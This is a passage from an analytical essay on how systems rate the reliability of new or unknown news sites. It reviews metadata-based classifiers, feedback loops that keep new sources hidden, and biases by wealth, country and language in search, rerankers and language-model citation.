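Basu makes a stronger claim in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, that a belief can itself wrong someone, apart from anything the believer does. The paper opens with a diner who mistakes another guest for a waiter and asks where his water is. Basu also defends moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. On a common version of this view, a belief needs more evidence when a mistake would do more moral harm.

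Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, object that this cannot easily explain degrees of confidence. They imagine a recovering drinker who comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled. The drinker's partner goes from 10% to 80% confident that the drinking has started again, without quite believing it. This would hurt much as an outright belief would, yet it is hard to see why morality should forbid the partner to take account of the smell. Enoch and Spectre think the moral duties apply to what people do around a belief, such as how much evidence they gather before acting.

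Their objection applies here because a metadata prior is a degree of confidence. If they are right, raising the estimate for the town paper from 10% to 25% wrongs nobody, although blocking the paper or refusing to look further might. Bolinger also allows people to raise their confidence in line with properly justified statistics while they keep looking. So this argument limits what an operator may do with the 25%, but does not require ignoring it.

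### How a low score prevents its own correction

A low score can keep an operator from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) studies this problem in hiring. In its model, firms hire one after another and learn from past hires how to interpret the characteristics of candidates from different groups. None of the firms is prejudiced, but each cares only about its own next hire. If the early data happen to make a minority group look less skilled than it is, firms stop hiring from that group and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. When the groups are equally skilled, this is inefficient as well as unfair.

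*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a review, describes a similar finding by the economists Che, Kim and Zhong. In markets where buyers rely on ratings, society can get stuck knowing little about the quality of a disfavoured group.

The formula for a starting value that fades shows how this could happen to a news source. Suppose a system shows a source only while its estimated accuracy is at least 0.7, and checkers examine only what the system shows. The group average counts as much as four checked claims. The source is good, and each of its claims has a 90% chance of being correct.

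| Starting estimate | Chance that the system hides the source for good | Correct claims in a row needed to reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 23% | None |
| 0.50 | 100% | 3 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 6 |

A source that starts at 0.75 is visible, but an early mistake can hide it permanently. If its first claim is wrong, which happens 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 3/5, or 0.6, and the system hides the source. If the first claim is correct and the second is wrong, which happens another 9% of the time, the estimate falls to 4/6, which is also too low. Later mistakes add about 4%. Sources that start at 0.50 or 0.25 would need only a few correct claims to become visible, but nobody ever checks their claims.

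Giving every source the same starting score does not solve this problem. If that score is 0.75, almost a quarter of the good sources still disappear because of bad luck, and if it is 0.50, readers never see newcomers. Continuing to check sources that the system has hidden does help. With one check a month, a source that starts at 0.25 can reach the threshold in six months if all its claims are correct, or in ten if one of the first six is wrong.

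Most search engines rank weak sources low instead of hiding them, but the effect can be similar. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) uses a pattern from the logs of AltaVista, an early search engine, in which a result's visits are inversely proportional to its position raised to the power of 1.5. If the first result gets 1,000 visits a day, the tenth gets about 32 and the hundredth gets one. Suppose that one visit in a thousand leads somebody to check a claim. Somebody would then check a claim on the hundredth result about once every three years, and six checks would take about 16 years.

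A real outlet can also find readers through social media or word of mouth, so the trap is weaker for outlets that don't depend on search. The trap is strongest when many systems copy the same ratings.

### Reserving attention for untried sources

Pandey and colleagues propose that search engines fill about one in ten results with pages chosen at random from those that no monitored user has visited. The search engine could leave the first result unchanged, since people often expect to find a particular page there. In their simulations, this amount of randomness gave most of the possible benefit, because good new pages became popular sooner.

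They also tried a simpler version on a website of several thousand jokes and quotations. Over 45 days, 962 volunteers visited and could vote on whether each item was funny. One group saw the items ranked strictly by popularity, while the other saw new items just below position 20. The second group's share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher.

This is encouraging, but readers can judge a joke for themselves. They can't tell from the water story whether the company hid the tests, and a false scoop might be more popular than a dull, accurate report. For news, then, the reserved places need to come with checks. Otherwise, the system will identify the newcomers that attract readers rather than the reliable ones.

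Google has a rule of this kind for its quality raters, more than 10,000 people worldwide who evaluate search results. Its *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) state that small websites may have little or no reputation information and that this "is not indicative of high or low quality." Raters should then pay extra attention to other aspects of the page, especially if the topic could affect people's health, finances or safety. The September 2025 edition was still current in April 2026, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026).

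Google also tells raters to ignore a site's traffic statistics, for which MBFC awards up to two points. But Google does not start every site from the same point. A page on a topic such as water safety can get the lowest rating if it gives no information about who is responsible for the site. The town paper would probably need to identify itself to avoid that rating.

The rule applies to Google's raters, not to its ranking software. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* explains that raters help the company judge whether a change to Search is an improvement, and that their scores do not directly move a site up or down. In May 2026, John Mueller of Google repeated that the guidelines are not a guide to ranking (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). So Google may tell its raters that a missing reputation is neutral while its software treats new sites as suspect, as the leaked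 note about "fresh spam" suggests.

### What an equal start costs

Even if every source starts at the same point, someone has to choose that point. In the thousand-site example, giving every site the average 10% chance of being unreliable would be too lenient on the new domains and too harsh on the older ones. Starting every site at 50% would be far too harsh on both. The designer also has to set the minimum score a source needs to be shown to readers, and this can matter more than whether the starting scores are equal.

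Checking also takes time. At half an hour per site, an editor who picked sites at random would need about 300 hours to find as many unreliable ones as they would find in 120 hours of checking the new domains. Readers would therefore have longer to come across the unreliable sites before the editor found them.

The most serious problem is that anyone can create new sources in bulk. Pandey and colleagues found that reserving places for new pages helped more when those pages appeared slowly, because fewer were competing for the places. Their model doesn't include a surge of low-quality pages, since every page that disappears is replaced by a new one of equal quality.

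Suppose that 100 honest newcomers share 1,000 reserved places a month, so each gets ten. If one operator then adds 9,900 machine-written sites, each site gets one place every ten months, and the operator gets 99% of the places. Treating all sites alike therefore gives the operator 9,900 times as many places as each honest publisher.

A system could instead give each operator an equal share. If it recognised that the 9,900 sites belonged together, the honest newcomers would again get almost ten places each. This requires metadata, such as the shared advertising account that exposed the false Quebec papers, but only to count publishers, not to guess whether they are honest. It can still go wrong, because a careful operator will hide the connections, and unrelated customers of a cheap host may share a server or a certificate.

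A system can also look for mass production in the content itself. Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* do not count automatically translating thousands of existing pages as effort if nobody oversees it. Raters give the lowest rating to pages with little effort or originality that add nothing to what is already online. This test does not penalise a site for being new, but it brings back the work of examining the pages.

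### Using metadata only to order the checks

A compromise is to give every unknown source the same standing and use metadata only to decide which ones to check first. One of Bolinger's examples shows why this is easier to defend. A member of the Cosmos Club wants a drink and walks towards a man who looks like an attendant. All the attendants wear nameplates, so if the guess is wrong, the member will notice before saying anything and will have wasted only a short walk.

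A wrong guess about a new domain also does little harm if a checker looks at the site before anyone penalises it. An early check may even help the town paper. If the laboratory confirms the water story, the paper starts building a track record while other new sites are still waiting to be checked.

This only works if readers can see the paper in the meantime. If an aggregator holds back every flagged story until somebody has checked it, waiting in the queue delays the story, and for a scoop a two-day delay can be as bad as a block. If the system hides all newcomers until they pass a check, the sources at the back of the queue suffer most.

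The order of checks can also make equally accurate sources look unequally accurate. Suppose that new and old outlets both get 5% of their stories wrong, but checkers examine ten stories from each new outlet and two from each old one. They will find at least one error at 40% of the new outlets and 10% of the old ones. A rule like MBFC's, which rewards outlets with no failed fact checks, would favour the old outlets. Scoring outlets by the share of checked stories that were wrong would remove this bias on average, although two stories are too few to judge any single outlet. If the order depends on country or language, the extra scrutiny falls on particular groups of journalists, who also have to spend time answering the checkers' questions.

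Unreliable sites that look respectable also escape attention. An editor who checks only the 240 new domains misses the 40 unreliable sites on older domains. If a designer then trains a classifier on the results, every unreliable site in the data will have a new domain, so the classifier can't learn to recognize unreliable sites on older ones.

The editor can reduce this problem by reserving some checks for randomly chosen older domains. Moving 24 of the 240 checks to these domains would lower the expected number of unreliable sites found from 60 to about 55, but the editor would begin to learn how often older sites are unreliable. The 24 checks would find only one or two unreliable sites, so a useful estimate would take several rounds.

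## How well metadata predicts the reliability of news sites

Using metadata to decide which sites to check first saves time only if unreliable news sites differ from reliable ones in age, hosting or ownership. Metadata works well for detecting phishing, but there is less evidence that it works for news. Several research teams have trained classifiers on news sites and reported high scores, but most tested them on sites that had already been rated, where unreliable sites were common and most reliable ones were long established.

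### Thirty-three features and a live trial

In 2020, Hounsel and colleagues took the kind of classifier that security researchers use against phishing and tried it on news sites. Of its 33 features, 18 describe the domain's name, registration and name servers, nine describe its security certificate and six its hosting. The researchers merged lists of disinformation sites from fact-checkers, newsrooms and academics, and kept only sites that looked like news outlets but departed significantly from the norms of journalism. They included satire that readers could easily take seriously. They compared these 551 sites with 553 news sites, about half of them local media, and 555 sites that carried no news.

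The classifier's AUC of 0.95 for disinformation seems to reflect both an easy task, telling disinformation sites from shops and blogs, and a hard one, telling them from newspapers. The most important feature was whether the domain name contained a word such as "herald" or "tribune". Hounsel and colleagues say that such words separate real and fake news sites alike from other sites, so they are probably little help in telling the fake ones from the real ones.

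By the time the team measured the 758 disinformation sites on the merged lists, 575 (76%) were offline, showed only a parking page or served spam or malware. The team rebuilt the old features of 368 of these from web archives and historical records, and dropped the rest. As a result, about a third of the disinformation sites in the training data were live, compared with all of the news sites.

A classifier could therefore score well partly by learning to tell dead sites from live ones. Hounsel and colleagues raise this possibility but leave a test on live sites to future work. The problem seems especially likely to affect two features, whether the site's certificate has expired (10th in importance) and whether it has one at all (12th), because abandoned sites often let their certificates lapse. How much this inflated the score depends on how accurately the team reconstructed the dead sites'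 original settings.

Hounsel and colleagues' results provide weaker evidence for domain age than their text suggests. In their table of 33 features, the time since a domain's registration ranks 21st, its lifespan from registration to expiry 22nd, and the time left until expiry 23rd, although they call lifespan "one of the most predictive features". The dates may matter more together than these ranks suggest, because the three features overlap and a random forest, the type of classifier they used, tends to split the credit among overlapping features. The hosting company ranks fifth on its own.

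In the five-day trial, the classifier processed 1,326,151 sites from feeds of new registrations, new certificates and links on Twitter and Reddit. The team then checked 100 sites from each predicted class by hand. The precision of 0.05 means that five of the 100 sites flagged as disinformation were actually disinformation. With such a small sample, the true precision could be from about 2% to 11%.

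Hounsel and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall besides the rarity of disinformation sites. Disinformation sites may have changed since fact-checkers compiled the lists, and the classifier may have learned quirks of the training data, such as which sites were dead. The trial cannot separate these causes.

Systems that analyse content can also perform worse in live use. According to Hounsel and colleagues, a system that Chen and Freire built in 2020 using article text and page markup had an AUC of 0.97 on historical data but performed significantly worse in a live trial.

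Earlier, in 2018, Baly and colleagues combined metadata with content, using each outlet's articles, Wikipedia page, Twitter account, traffic and web address to predict its factual accuracy and political bias. Hounsel and colleagues put the combined accuracy of these predictions at about 0.5 and describe their own classifier as better. The comparison is loose because rating news outlets' accuracy and bias is a different task from recognising sites already on lists of hoaxes.

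### Fake news sites that were zero days old

Papadopoulos and Markatos reported an even higher score for their system, FNDaaS, whose best classifier reached an AUC of 0.967. They took 637 fake and 1,183 real news sites from Media Bias/Fact Check and computed 187 features for each. These included the history of the domain and its IP address, but also how the front page was built and how quickly it loaded. They kept the 35 most useful features, choosing that number partly because it gave the highest test accuracy, which probably inflates the result a little.

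When they removed eight features based on registration, address and ownership data, the AUC fell to 0.867. The published detection and error rates hide how much the classifier lost, because they average the results for fake and real sites. If the test set had the same mix of sites as the whole collection, the rates imply the following:

| Features used | Fake sites caught | Real sites wrongly flagged |
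|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 88% | 6.7% |
| 27, without registration, address and ownership data | 57% | 4.9% |

The eight features seem to account for just over a third of the fake sites that the full classifier caught, so the quality of the data on those features matters.

The most striking difference was in domain age. The median was 6,197 days (17 years) for the real sites and 0 days for the fake ones, and almost 90% of the fake sites' domains had an age close to zero. If these figures were right, domain age would be a nearly perfect test for fake news.

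The domain ages of zero are probably wrong. The same fake sites had held their current IP addresses for a median of 815.5 days, which would be impossible if the domains were new. Media Bias/Fact Check had also reviewed the sites before the researchers collected them, so they could hardly have been brand new. Most likely, many of the zeros stand for missing dates. Papadopoulos and Markatos mention that they filled in missing values where appropriate, but they do not discuss the zeros.

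Some of the domains might instead have expired, or been re-registered after expiring, which would leave no registration date or a very recent one. But the median fake site's front page had 1,778 elements and about 155 KB of text, far more than a typical parking page, so many of the sites with an age of zero must still have been running. This too is an inference from the published medians, and only the raw data could confirm or refute it.

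If the zeros are missing values, the classifier may have learned which sites its data suppliers had no record of. That could still separate the two groups in this collection, but it wouldn't show whether new sites are unreliable. *CRED-1* (2026), an open dataset of credibility scores for web domains, avoids this problem by giving missing data no weight. Its formula gives age a weight of only 0.05, and the age score reaches its maximum at 20 years. If the age is missing, that weight goes to the site's category, such as "fake" or "mixed".

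Papadopoulos and Markatos also tested the classifier on 100 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated more recently. It flagged 19 as fake, 14 of them correctly (74%). Of the 24 sites it rated most likely to be real, 22 were (92%). It narrowly classified another seven as real, but six of those were fake. The abstract reports an accuracy of 77% to 92% on new sites, but these three groups contain only 50 of the 100, and the classifier's predictions for the rest were less confident.

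The trial found that several of the fake sites had similar designs and names ending in "catholictribune.com", each with a different American state in its name. This is the same kind of operation as the false Quebec papers, where one operator copies a template many times.

Under one version of the design, internet providers would block flagged sites for all their customers or redirect readers to a warning. Papadopoulos and Markatos concede that one could ask "how newer or less stable news sources would be treated", which is the main question for a town paper that is three weeks old. They call it beyond the scope of their study and leave it to the wider debate about how trusted organisations label news sites.

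### Brazilian newspapers and their imitators

In a smaller study, *Automatic Inference of Brazilian Websites' Reliability for Combating Fake News* (2025), de Mendonça, Moraes and Mattos tested similar features outside the English-speaking web. They used 90 members of Brazil's national newspaper association as their reliable sites. To find unreliable ones, they started from sites named in a congressional inquiry into fake news and searched Google for other sites that cited them as a source. This gave them 132 sites without a fact-checker having to examine any, but the list could have included sites that quoted a false story to correct it.

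The study's main comparison gives its best classifier an accuracy of 77%, but a later table and the conclusion give 84%, with an AUC of 0.91. Calling every site unreliable would have been right 59% of the time. With 222 sites and more than 200 columns of data, the classifier could easily have learned patterns that exist only in this sample, and each test set held just 45 or so sites. The conclusion also contains several paragraphs about urban behaviour in Curitiba and London that clearly belong to another paper.

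Reliable sites tended to have older domains, later expiry dates and longer-lasting certificates. But when de Mendonça and colleagues removed features based on the wording of the web address, most of the classifiers fell below 70% accuracy. The length of the subdomain, the part before the site's main name, was one of the most important features. It averaged three characters for reliable sites, which suggests "www". The newspapers' addresses came from a membership directory and the others from search results, so this feature may partly reflect where the researchers found them.

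### What a page loads from other companies

A news page usually requests adverts, fonts and visitor statistics from other companies' servers when it loads, and those servers may send requests of their own. In *Probing the third-party infrastructure of digital news on the Web* (2025), Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel used these chains of requests to predict whether NewsGuard had rated a site trustworthy. They crawled 5,478 sites every day for seven months and recorded how many requests each page made, how many companies received them and how these numbers changed.

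Their best model used the 4,660 sites with at least 50 days of data and had an AUC of 0.81. This score is lower than the others but probably more believable, because the sample is much larger, all the sites were live during the crawl, and no site appeared in both the training and the test data. The main weakness is that 152 sites detected the crawler and had to be left out, and these may differ from the rest.

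Pages on trustworthy sites made more requests, contacting a median of 25 outside domains, compared with 11 for untrustworthy sites. Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel suspect that untrustworthy sites have fewer resources and simpler pages. They say the result contrasts sharply with a 2022 study by Han and colleagues, which found that misinformation sites relied more heavily on outside services.

Papadopoulos and Markatos found a similar pattern in page size. The median front page was 2.31 MB for real news sites and 1.03 MB for fake ones. In both studies, a page full of advertising and tracking code counts in a site's favour, so a newly launched newspaper that has not sold adverts would be at a disadvantage.

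### Links, articles and sharing

Links from other sites also count as metadata, because they do not depend on what the site itself publishes. Search engines have long used these links to compute PageRank, a score that rises with the number and standing of the pages that link to a page. Kadkhoda, Bertani and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach to supporting fact-checking and mitigating misinformation and disinformation*, trained a model on expert ratings of news domains and found that features based on PageRank reduced its errors the most.

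The paper describes the model's performance on test data as moderate. An earlier version gives a mean absolute error of 0.12, meaning the predicted scores were off by 0.12 on average. Whether this is good depends on how much the ratings vary. If they vary little, a model could also get a low error by giving every site the average score.

*CrediBench* makes that comparison possible. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) built this dataset from monthly snapshots of the web, each with more than 40 million domains and about a billion links. They tested several methods on 11,520 news domains whose scores, from 0 to 1, combine the ratings of six expert sources. For the December 2024 snapshot, the average errors were:

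| What the model used | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every site gets the average score) | 0.167 |
| A language model given only the domain name | 0.162 |
| The same language model with web search | 0.158 |
| Some of the features from Kadkhoda and colleagues | 0.145 |
| Links between sites | 0.128 |
| Text of the sites' pages | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 |

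In this test, links alone cut the error in predicting a site's reliability by 23% compared with guessing the average, and the text of its pages alone cut it by 29%. Combining the two helped a little more, but even the best model cut the error by only about a third.

The figure of 0.145 probably understates how well Kadkhoda and colleagues' method works, because the team that rebuilt it could reproduce only the features that its own data supported. When the team rebuilt another link-based method in the same way, the error was 0.428, far worse than guessing.

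Without web search, the language model GPT-5-mini gave no rating for about 20% of the news domains, almost always because it lacked information about them.

Links are least useful for new sites. Kondrup and colleagues removed domains with fewer than three links from their data by default, so a new local paper might not appear at all. The link model's largest single error (0.76) was also bigger than the text model's (0.51), which they think may be due to domains with few links. *SCENT*, a link-based tool from the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, has the same problem. It partly relies on the idea that two sites are probably similar in credibility if the same other sites link to both, which doesn't help with a site that nobody links to.

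A new outlet can publish several articles in its first week but may wait months for other sites to link to it, so its text is available sooner than its link data.

How people share a site's stories also provides information about its reliability. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) studied 24,658 English-language Telegram chats, mostly from 2017 to 2023. They connected two news domains if people shared both in the same chats more often than chance would predict. Connected domains tended to be similarly reliable, but the correlation was only 0.22.

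They then trained models to sort 6,106 domains into reliable, questionable and unreliable. A model that labeled every site in the test set questionable would have been right 45% of the time.

| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average score of connected domains | 38% |
| How often and how quickly people shared the site's links | 47% |
| Sharing patterns and the network | 53% |
| Text of the articles | 55% |
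| Text and the network | 63% |

Adding the network improved the results in every comparison, which is what Keßler and colleagues set out to show. They did not try to build the best possible classifier. Without the text, the best model identified only 42 of the 171 unreliable domains, compared with 101 when it also had the text. A filter that relied only on sharing would therefore miss about three quarters of them, and it would have no data on a site publishing its first story.

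### Why good scores fall in practice

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of unreliable sites and wrongly flags 10% of reliable ones. On a balanced test set, 90% of the sites it flags are unreliable. If only 1% of sites are unreliable, a batch of 1,000 contains 10 unreliable sites and 990 reliable ones. The classifier flags 9 of the 10 and 99 of the 990, so its precision is 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

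The published classifiers would do no better than this illustration by much, and one would do worse:

| Classifier | Unreliable sites caught | Reliable sites wrongly flagged | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and Markatos, all features (estimated rates) | 88% | 6.7% | 12% |
| Papadopoulos and Markatos, reduced features (estimated rates) | 57% | 4.9% | 11% |
| Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel | 67% | 23% | 3% |

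A base rate of 1% may be too low for a list that contains only news sites. In the third-party request data, NewsGuard considered 21% of the sites untrustworthy. Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel balanced the numbers of trustworthy and untrustworthy sites before testing, and got a precision of 0.74. On their original mix of sites, the same detection and error rates would give a precision of about 0.44.

These calculations also assume that the classifier makes errors at the same rate on new sites as it did in the test. But a classifier trained mostly on old, reliable sites and young, unreliable ones is likely to flag a much larger share of new, reliable sites than its published error rate suggests. The real news sites in FNDaaS had a median domain age of 17 years, and the reliable sites in Brazil were members of a national association. None of the studies reports how often its classifier flagged reliable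 outlets in their first few months.

The web also changes quickly, and only about half of the links in the November 2024 snapshot were still there in December. In a separate test, Kondrup and colleagues trained classifiers to separate credible domains from non-credible ones, then applied them to the next month's snapshot. The accuracy of a classifier that used only links fell from 74% in November to 54% in December, when giving every site the same label would have scored 53%. The accuracy of a version that also used text fell only from 82% to 79%.

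Phishing datasets supplied 98% of the labels in that test, so the result may exaggerate how quickly a news classifier would lose accuracy. The same data suggest that detecting phishing and detecting misinformation have little in common. When Kondrup and colleagues trained a classifier only on misinformation sites and tested it on domains of every kind, it was right 47% of the time, which is worse than giving every site the same label. High scores on phishing are therefore a poor guide to how well metadata works on news.

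### Which features have the most support

The studies used different sites and measured importance differently, so any ranking of the features is a judgment. This ranking gives the most weight to large samples, live sites and results that more than one team found.

| Rank | Feature | Evidence for it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Links from other sites | Most useful for Kadkhoda and colleagues; clearly better than guessing for Kondrup and colleagues | New sites have few or none |
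| 2 | Size and complexity of the page | Two studies agree, one with 4,660 live sites | Han and colleagues found the opposite for outside services |
| 3 | Registration and expiry dates | Reliable sites had older domains in three studies | Low ranks in one study, doubtful data in another |
| 4 | Hosting company and registrar | Clear differences in the American and Brazilian data | Many honest sites use cheap hosts |
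| 5 | Hidden owner | More common among unreliable sites in Brazil; 9th of 33 for Hounsel and colleagues | Most owners are now hidden |
| 6 | Words in the domain name | Highest rank for Hounsel and colleagues | Mainly separates news from other sites |
| 7 | Security certificate | Lasts longer on reliable sites in Brazil | Added little as a group for Hounsel and colleagues |
| 8 | Server country | None | Two studies found it of little use |

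An unknown source is less likely to have the best-supported feature than any other, so for the town paper a system would have to rely mostly on the page, the registration date and the host.

Domain age ranks third because the studies agree on its direction but not on its strength. The strength they find may depend largely on which unreliable sites they include. Three quarters of the sites on the hoax lists that Hounsel and colleagues merged were already gone. By contrast, *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (Williams, Carragher and Carley, 2024) dropped only 193 of the 11,520 domains rated by experts (less than 2%), mostly because they appeared dead or inactive. The expert ratings include many reliable outlets, which explains part of the gap, but they also cover unreliable publishers that have survived for years.

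A rule against new domains is best suited to catching short-lived hoax sites. It would miss a publisher such as Infowars, which has been online since 1999 and would get the maximum age score in *CRED-1*.

Hosting is a weaker signal than its high rank in the American study suggests. Hounsel and colleagues found mass-market hosts such as GoDaddy and Namecheap much more often among disinformation sites. In Brazil, nearly 50% of the reliable sites used Cloudflare, a large network and security company, compared with less than 30% of the unreliable ones. If the figures were exactly 50% and 30%, not using Cloudflare would have a likelihood ratio of 70/50, or 1.4, for unreliability. If 10% of all sites were unreliable, a site that didn't use Cloudflare would then have about a 13% chance of being unreliable.

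De Mendonça and colleagues found the server's country of little use for judging Brazilian news sites, as Hounsel and colleagues had in their own study. Unreliable sites used servers in a wider range of countries, but the difference in location between reliable and unreliable sites was not statistically significant. Both kinds of publisher in Brazil rent space from large foreign hosting companies, so it is hard to tell who runs a site from its server's country.

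## Whether the features stand in for wealth, country, language and affiliation

A feature that separates reliable news sites from unreliable ones may do so partly by picking out publishers with little money, or publishers in certain countries. Such a feature is a proxy for wealth or country, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a rule against cheap hosting may count against honest publishers who can't afford better hosting.

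### How to test for a proxy

A designer can start by comparing equally reliable sources in different groups. Suppose two countries have 900 reliable news sites each, and a filter flags every domain under two years old. Of the reliable sites, 20% are that young in the first country, where most newspapers went online long ago, and 50% in the second, where the online press is newer. The filter wrongly flags 180 sites in the first country and 450 in the second, although its rule does not mention countries.

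The designer also has to check whether the feature still predicts reliability within each country. Suppose that each one has 100 unreliable sites as well, and that 60 of them are on young domains:

| | First country | Second country | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sites flagged | 180 of 900 (20%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 630 of 1,800 (35%) |
| Unreliable sites flagged | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
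| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Precision | 25% | 12% | 16% |

Domain age is a proxy for country here, but it is also evidence about reliability, fairly good in the first country and weak in the second. A designer who saw only the combined figures would rely on domain age too little in the first country and too much in the second.

A separate age limit for each country would help. If the filter used a lower limit in the second country, so that only 20% of reliable sites fell below it, the filter would wrongly flag 180 sites there too. But the lower limit might also let more unreliable sites through.

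No published study seems to make both comparisons for news sites. Most of the evidence comes from web security, search, language models and academic peer review. Many of the experiments keep the content the same and change one fact about its source. They can show whether that fact changes how the content is treated, but not whether it would help predict reliability in real use.

### Wealth

Several features that count in a site's favour cost money. A small publisher can rent space on a shared server for a few dollars a month and get a free certificate from Let's Encrypt. A certificate whose issuer has verified the organisation typically costs about $50 to several hundred dollars a year, and a dedicated server often costs $100 a month or more. Registrars that specialise in large companies, such as CSC, generally give prices only on request.

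Suppose an outlet pays $200 a year for a certificate and $1,200 for a server. The $1,400 total is less than 2% of one person's yearly income in a country where the average is $80,000, but 70% in a country where the average is $2,000. Two reporters running an outlet in the poorer country would probably choose a cheap host and a free certificate, however careful their reporting was.

Cheap hosting may partly reflect a publisher's wealth, but nobody seems to have measured how much it does for news sites. Hounsel and colleagues found that disinformation sites used mass-market hosts and registrars more often, but they did not compare publishers with similar budgets. Their result could mean that deceptive publishers choose cheap services, that poor publishers do, or both. Cloudflare, which was more common among the reliable sites in Brazil, has a free plan, so not every useful feature is expensive.

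The evidence of a wealth effect is better for the filters that developers use to choose text for training language models. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on high school newspapers. The quality filter for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, was more likely to rate text as high quality if it came from a wealthier, more educated or urban area. The filter had learned to prefer pages that resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books. The earlier paper, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), also reported that the filter's scores did not correspond to factual accuracy, which makes them a poor guide to reliability.

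The pattern may not hold between countries. When Lucy and colleagues applied ten filters to a much larger set of websites, they found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and its websites' scores.

### Country

A server's location is a poor guide to where a site comes from. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to assign pages to countries, then looked up where the servers were. They checked random samples of 1,000 addresses at each of several levels of confidence. Where they had evidence from earlier crawls of the web, the two countries matched for only 17% to 22% of pages. Both signals are noisy, and some mismatches are probably pages assigned to the wrong country. But many are real, because a site's owner can rent a server almost anywhere. One example in the paper is a site with Egyptian recipes in Arabic on a .com domain,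 delivered by a French network.

A rule against servers in a particular country would therefore miss many of that country's publishers and catch some foreign ones. Outlets in poorer countries may rent servers abroad more often because they have fewer local data centres to choose from, but that is a guess. The study did not look specifically at news pages or compare rich countries with poor ones.

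Some website operators also block visitors by country. *403 Forbidden* (2018), by Allison McDonald and colleagues, tested access to 10,000 popular sites from 177 countries and found such blocking in nearly all the countries. The rates were highest in Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia, and American sanctions probably explain much of the blocking by financial sites. The blocking directly affects readers, but it could also distort a newspaper's rating if the paper blocks foreign visitors to fend off attacks and a rater's software abroad records the site as dead.

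Shared internet addresses are a clearer case of unequal treatment. IPv4, the older addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks decades ago. Internet providers elsewhere often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. In a 2025 study, *One IP address, many users*, Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses and compared how websites treated them.

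Cloudflare's customers limited requests from shared IP addresses three times as often as requests from other addresses, even though bots sent a similar median share of the requests (4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for others) and a lower mean share (7% against 13.1%). Address sharing is especially common in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia, so people there are more likely to lose access because of what somebody else did.

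The number of requests may explain the difference. Slides from a talk by Cloudflare (2025) report that shared addresses send 16 times as many requests as others, so a limit on requests per address would affect them more often even if it ignored country. The limit is a proxy in the sense used here because its designers assumed that each address had one user, which is wrong more often in poorer regions.

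The Cloudflare study concerns visitors, but cheap hosting can affect publishers in a similar way. An honest newspaper could lose points with ScamAdviser because it shares a server with a scam shop. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens to news sites, or whether it happens more in poorer countries.

Language models can also treat people differently by country. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, asked five models to play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. Three large models favoured requesters from the Global South, and two small ones favoured the Global North. The large models mostly seemed to respond to need, since their preference was weak or absent when the two countries had equal incomes. Deciding who needs a paper is different from deciding whom to believe, so these results are weak evidence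 about how models judge reliability. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' agreement with political statements changed depending on whether the supposed speaker was from China, the United States or France.

### Language

An AI search service typically finds a few dozen candidate passages, uses a program called a reranker to choose the best few, and passes those to a language model that writes the answer and cites its sources. A source in the wrong language can be passed over at each stage.

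A keyword search looks for the words in the query, so it mostly returns documents in the same language. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) found this in the top 100 results of a standard keyword method, while a neural method that compares meanings returned many more documents in other languages. Some preference for the searcher's language is sensible, since the searcher may have to read the page. *MLAIRE* (2026) measured that preference separately for 33 retrieval systems and found that the usual scores may not show whether a system ranks the version in the searcher's language first.

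*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested the next stage, reranking, on questions in 13 languages, with Wikipedia as the source. Most of the five passages the rerankers chose were in English or the language of the question. For one widely used reranker, the paper gives the combined share as "around 60%" in one place and "more than 70%" in another.

This would be reasonable if those two languages had the best evidence. To find out, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 candidate passages for each question by language, had a model write a separate answer from each language's passages, and kept the best answer. With one model, the average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6 out of 100. The score measures how much of the correct answer's text the model reproduced. The passages behind the best answers came from many languages.

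That is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether language predicts usefulness, and it suggests that the rerankers relied on language too much. But the method exaggerates the gap. Taking the best of several attempts raises the score even if all the languages are equally useful. The researchers also split the credit when several languages gave equally good answers, and this makes the useful evidence look more widely spread. Their second result is more convincing. A reranker trained on which passages had led to correct answers, whatever the language, chose passages that led to consistently better answers.

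The final stage is citation, which *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2025) tested in six models. Each model received an English question, several documents that helped to answer it, and a statement that one of the documents supported, and had to give that document's number. The researchers then translated only that document and repeated the test, so its content stayed the same apart from any translation errors.

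| Language of the document | Average of six models | Gemma 3 27B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74% | 86% | 60% |
| Spanish | 66% | 80% | 49% |
| Arabic | 61% | 78% | 43% |
| Bengali | 56% | 78% | 27% |
| Swahili | 50% | 74% | 22% |

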